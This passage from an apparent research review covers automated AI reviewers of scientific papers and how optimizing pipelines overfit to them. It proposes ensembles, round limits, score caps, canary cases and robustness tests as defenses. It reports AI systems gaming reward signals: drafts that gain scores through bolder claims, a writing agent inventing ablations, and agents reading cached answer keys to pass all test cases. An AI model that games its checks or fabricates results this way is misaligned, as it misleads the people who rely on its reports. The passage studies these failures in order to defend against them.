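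### Averaging several reviewers

Ensembles, which combine the scores of several models, reduce errors that differ from one model to the next. Early evidence comes from reward models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) extended the experiments of Gao and colleagues by training several proxies and combining their scores cautiously, either by using the lowest score or by subtracting a penalty when the proxies disagreed. Under best-of-n selection, both methods nearly eliminated the decline and improved final performance by up to 70% over a single proxy. Under reinforcement learning, the ensembles reduced overoptimization on their own and prevented it when combined with a small KL penalty.

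*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found that ensembles worked better when their members had been pretrained separately than when they differed only in fine-tuning, but even the separately pretrained members shared some errors. For instance, all the members overrated answers in the form of lists, so a chat model trained against their combined score wrote more lists. Neither averaging the scores nor taking the lowest one can remove an error that every member makes.

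More recent data suggest that automated reviewers share a lot of error. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann and colleagues report that scores from different AI reviewers correlated at 0.49, while AI and human scores correlated at 0.15. Hatzel and colleagues quote a figure from the same study for the correlation between human reviewers, which was 0.137.

We can make a rough estimate from these three numbers if we assume that a human score is the opinion people share about a paper plus independent noise. One human score then correlates with the shared opinion at √0.137, or 0.37, and one AI score correlates with it at 0.15/0.37, or 0.41. Shared human opinion therefore accounts for about 16% of the variance in AI scores. AI reviewers have 49% of their variance in common, and the other 33% of that 49% is agreement that people don't share. Under these assumptions,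 averaging five AI reviewers' scores would raise the correlation with shared human opinion from 0.41 to 0.53, and adding more reviewers could not raise it above 0.58.

That ceiling applies to ordinary papers. Optimization would probably lower it, because a pipeline optimizing an ensemble's average score gains most from features that every member overrates. Baumann and colleagues similarly argue that human reviewers' separate biases partly cancel out and that the same rewrite doesn't fool all of them.

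The AI Scientist's reviewer merges five reviews, but *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* reports that all five come from one model, o4-mini. Merging them therefore mainly reduces variation between that model's reviews. No published study seems to have optimized papers against an ensemble of different models and then checked the papers' quality. In Yang and colleagues' transfer results, average scores rose for every pair of guiding and held-out models, so taking the lowest of the three scores would probably not have stopped the rise.

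### Limits on samples and rounds

Some reviewer errors do harm only when a pipeline searches hard enough to find them. If one draft in 200 contains something that the reviewer badly overrates, a pipeline that chooses among four drafts has a 2% chance of encountering one, and a pipeline that chooses among 100 has a 39% chance. Limiting the number of drafts therefore helps even when nobody knows what the reviewer overrates. During training, a KL penalty similarly limits how far the model drifts from its starting point.

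The score alone can't determine when to stop optimizing. Suppose two pipelines both score 5.0, 5.8, 6.2 and 6.4 over successive rounds. In the first, every rise comes from a new experiment, while in the second, only the initial rise does and the rest come from bolder claims. No rule based on the scores could stop the second pipeline after its first rise and let the first continue. Waiting for the score to level off doesn't help either, because quality may have peaked several rounds earlier.

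Periodic expert checks can show whether the papers are still improving. A developer could save each paper's version from rounds 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 and have experts compare consecutive versions without knowing which is later. The experts should judge soundness separately from overall preference, ideally with access to the code and logs. The stopping point is the last round at which they still find a clear improvement. It should apply only to the same writer, reviewer and prompts, since changing any of them could change the round at which quality peaks.

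The cost depends on how small an improvement the study needs to detect. If experts prefer the later version for 70% of papers, about 47 papers give an 80% chance of detecting the preference at the 5% level. If they prefer it for 60%, the study needs about 194. At AppliedScientist's cost of $65 per paper for five rounds, 194 papers would cost about $12,600, excluding the experts' fees. Vats and colleagues evaluated 30 papers and say that this cost limited the number.

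Goel and colleagues came closest to testing such a rule in their work on research plans, where they chose an earlier version of their model after a stronger grader's scores stopped keeping pace. Loops that revise papers are limited to a fixed five, eight or ten rounds, but none of the studies discussed here used expert ratings to set the limit.

A cheaper check for overfitting could run between expert checks. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a system that rewrites prompts for reviewing contracts and code. The system hides some test cases from the models that propose changes, and it flags overfitting when the pass rate rises on the visible cases but not on the hidden ones. In the largest run, the pass rate rose by 11.1 percentage points on the visible cases and 10.5 on the hidden ones. The paper treats this as its best evidence of real improvement, but there were only 19 hidden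 cases, so the 10.5-point gain amounts to two more passing cases. A paper-writing pipeline could make a similar comparison using a held-out reviewer, but this would miss score gains that come from errors both reviewers share.

The same system allows at most three attempts to pass its model-based auditor. The optimizer retains the auditor's earlier objections, so a change accepted on the third attempt may be better or may only suit that auditor. According to the paper, the limit reduces this problem but doesn't solve it.

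### Score caps and mechanical checks

Some reviewers notice a serious fault but barely lower the score. In one case from the same paper, a model judge gave 4 out of 5 to a software library that contained production passwords and silently discarded errors, and it praised the error handling as defensive. Asking the judge to read more carefully would not have helped, because it had seen the relevant code and misjudged it.

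The paper proposes taking that judgment away from the model. One model would record the facts, a second would argue for a high score, a third would look for defects, and a fourth would verify them and decide. Certain verified defects would set a fixed cap on the rating. For instance, a critical memory leak would limit the robustness rating to 2 out of 5, however good the rest of the code was. This design has not been tested, even on code.

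An earlier attempt wrote capping rules into the judge's prompt, with little success. The judge's scores exactly matched the reference scores for 25 of 54 code directories at the start, 25 with a rule about memory leaks, and 23 after a later rule about another kind of leak. Making the judge write its reasons before its score raised the count to 28. These counts differ by only a few directories, each comes from a single run, and a model had produced 39 of the 54 reference scores. The results are therefore weak evidence against putting caps in a prompt, and they provide little evidence about caps that software enforces.

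For papers, a cap could also apply when a required fact is missing. In the blurring example, a rule might cap the score at 4 for any draft that omits the number of runs. Draft B would drop from 6 to 4, and best-of-four selection would no longer choose it. But the pipeline could regain the 6 by adding "averaged over five runs", whether or not the runs took place. The writing agent in *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* invented ablations in a similar situation, so the check would have to compare the stated number with the logs.

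Capping the score for defects encourages concealment if the reviewer can find a defect only when the manuscript admits it, because an honest draft receives the cap and a draft that hides the problem does not. Giving the reviewer access to the logs would help, as it would with the invention that a cap for missing facts encourages.

Software checks have worked better than prompt rules in the prompt-rewriting system. They rejected or reversed 13 changes in roughly 50 iterations. Six of the 13 had passed the model-based auditor and then lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. This tested the checks under real optimization, but not on papers. Such checks also catch only the faults that someone thought to list.

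The system also plants "canary" cases that no honest answer can pass, so a perfect score is a sign of cheating. The idea came from an accident in which agents found cached answer keys and passed all 47 cases in one test set, including a faulty case with an absurd expected answer. Without access to the files, the same system passed 68.1%. Nobody appears to have adapted this to a paper pipeline, but the reviewer could request an experiment that the pipeline cannot run. If the next draft reported results for it, the developers would know that the writer had fabricated them.

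### Tests before a reviewer goes into use

Before using a reviewer's score to guide anything, a developer can also measure how easily the score can be raised. Baumann and colleagues propose that an automated peer review system must preserve the diversity of reviewers' opinions and must not be trivial to manipulate. Before deploying such a system, they want conferences to test it against attacks, including simple rewriting, validate its accuracy at an acceptable false positive rate, and publish its prompts and model versions. They note that false positive rates can reach 35% in current tools for detecting errors in papers.

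As a narrower test, Yang and colleagues propose changing only a paper's presentation and checking whether its scores or scientific assessments improve substantially. They also recommend, but didn't test, scoring soundness from the methods, experiments and results before judging the writing, so that better prose has less influence on the scientific assessment.

Neither group sets a pass mark. Resistance to rewriting can't be the only criterion, because a reviewer that gave every paper the same score would resist manipulation perfectly and might even look fairly accurate by some measures. In Hatzel and colleagues' data, always answering 2.5 gave an average error of 0.68 against the mean human score, compared with 0.65 for the best combination of model and prompt. A useful test therefore needs papers with real improvements and real defects, to check that the score still responds to them.

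The rewriting experiments were already tests of this kind on papers under optimization, and the reviewers' scores rose in most of them. A future reviewer that passed would be shown to resist only the writing models and search methods used in the test. A stronger writing model or a longer search could still find weaknesses, so developers would need to repeat the test when either changed.

### Evaluating science as a reward-design problem

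Hullman (2026), in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, argues that no reviewer relying on proxies can fully resist gaming. Scientific quality has no fixed set of detectable signs, and authors who know which signs count will put more effort into those and less into the rest. Hullman therefore treats automated evaluation of science as a reward-design problem, in which the choice of signals shapes the research people do.

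The paper separates integrity checks, such as whether the citations exist and the code reproduces the reported numbers, from attempts to rank papers by scientific value. Hullman thinks current AI is well suited to integrity checks but warns against treating familiar signs of rigor as measures of value. A result can replicate and still be wrong, for example if every run trains on some of the test data. Passing the signals to human reviewers doesn't solve the problem, because busy people tend to rely on whatever a system flags.

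Hullman's position is compatible with that of Baumann and colleagues, though Hullman presents the two as conflicting. Baumann and colleagues' condition rules out systems that are *trivial* to manipulate, while Hullman argues that perfect resistance is impossible. A developer can require that manipulation be difficult and still plan for the manipulation that remains.

Hullman's practical proposal is that developers specify how a signal should inform a decision. Applied to the blurring example, the specification might look like this:

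| Component | Blurring example |
|---|---|
| What the developer wants to know | Whether the claimed gain in accuracy is real |
| Signal | The automated reviewer's soundness rating |
| Decision | Which of the four drafts to keep |
| Assumption linking them | Better-supported drafts get higher ratings, even after revision |
| Failure case | The draft omits that the experiment ran only once |
| Risk of misreading | Someone takes a high rating to mean that the reviewer checked the results |
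| Risk of adaptation | The pipeline improves the wording when it should repeat the experiment |

Writing down the linking assumption shows which evidence is missing, though it doesn't make the rating more accurate. Agreement with human scores on ordinary papers supports the first half of the assumption but doesn't test whether it holds "even after revision."

Hullman also illustrates a stronger standard, which is to calculate how much a signal improves a decision under stated assumptions. In a model fitted to psychology studies, knowing whether a result was significant or had replicated helped to judge how large the effect was relative to the noise, but not whether its reported direction was correct. A reviewer score might likewise help to find unclear papers but not false ones. Hullman doesn't test the approach on papers optimized against a reviewer.
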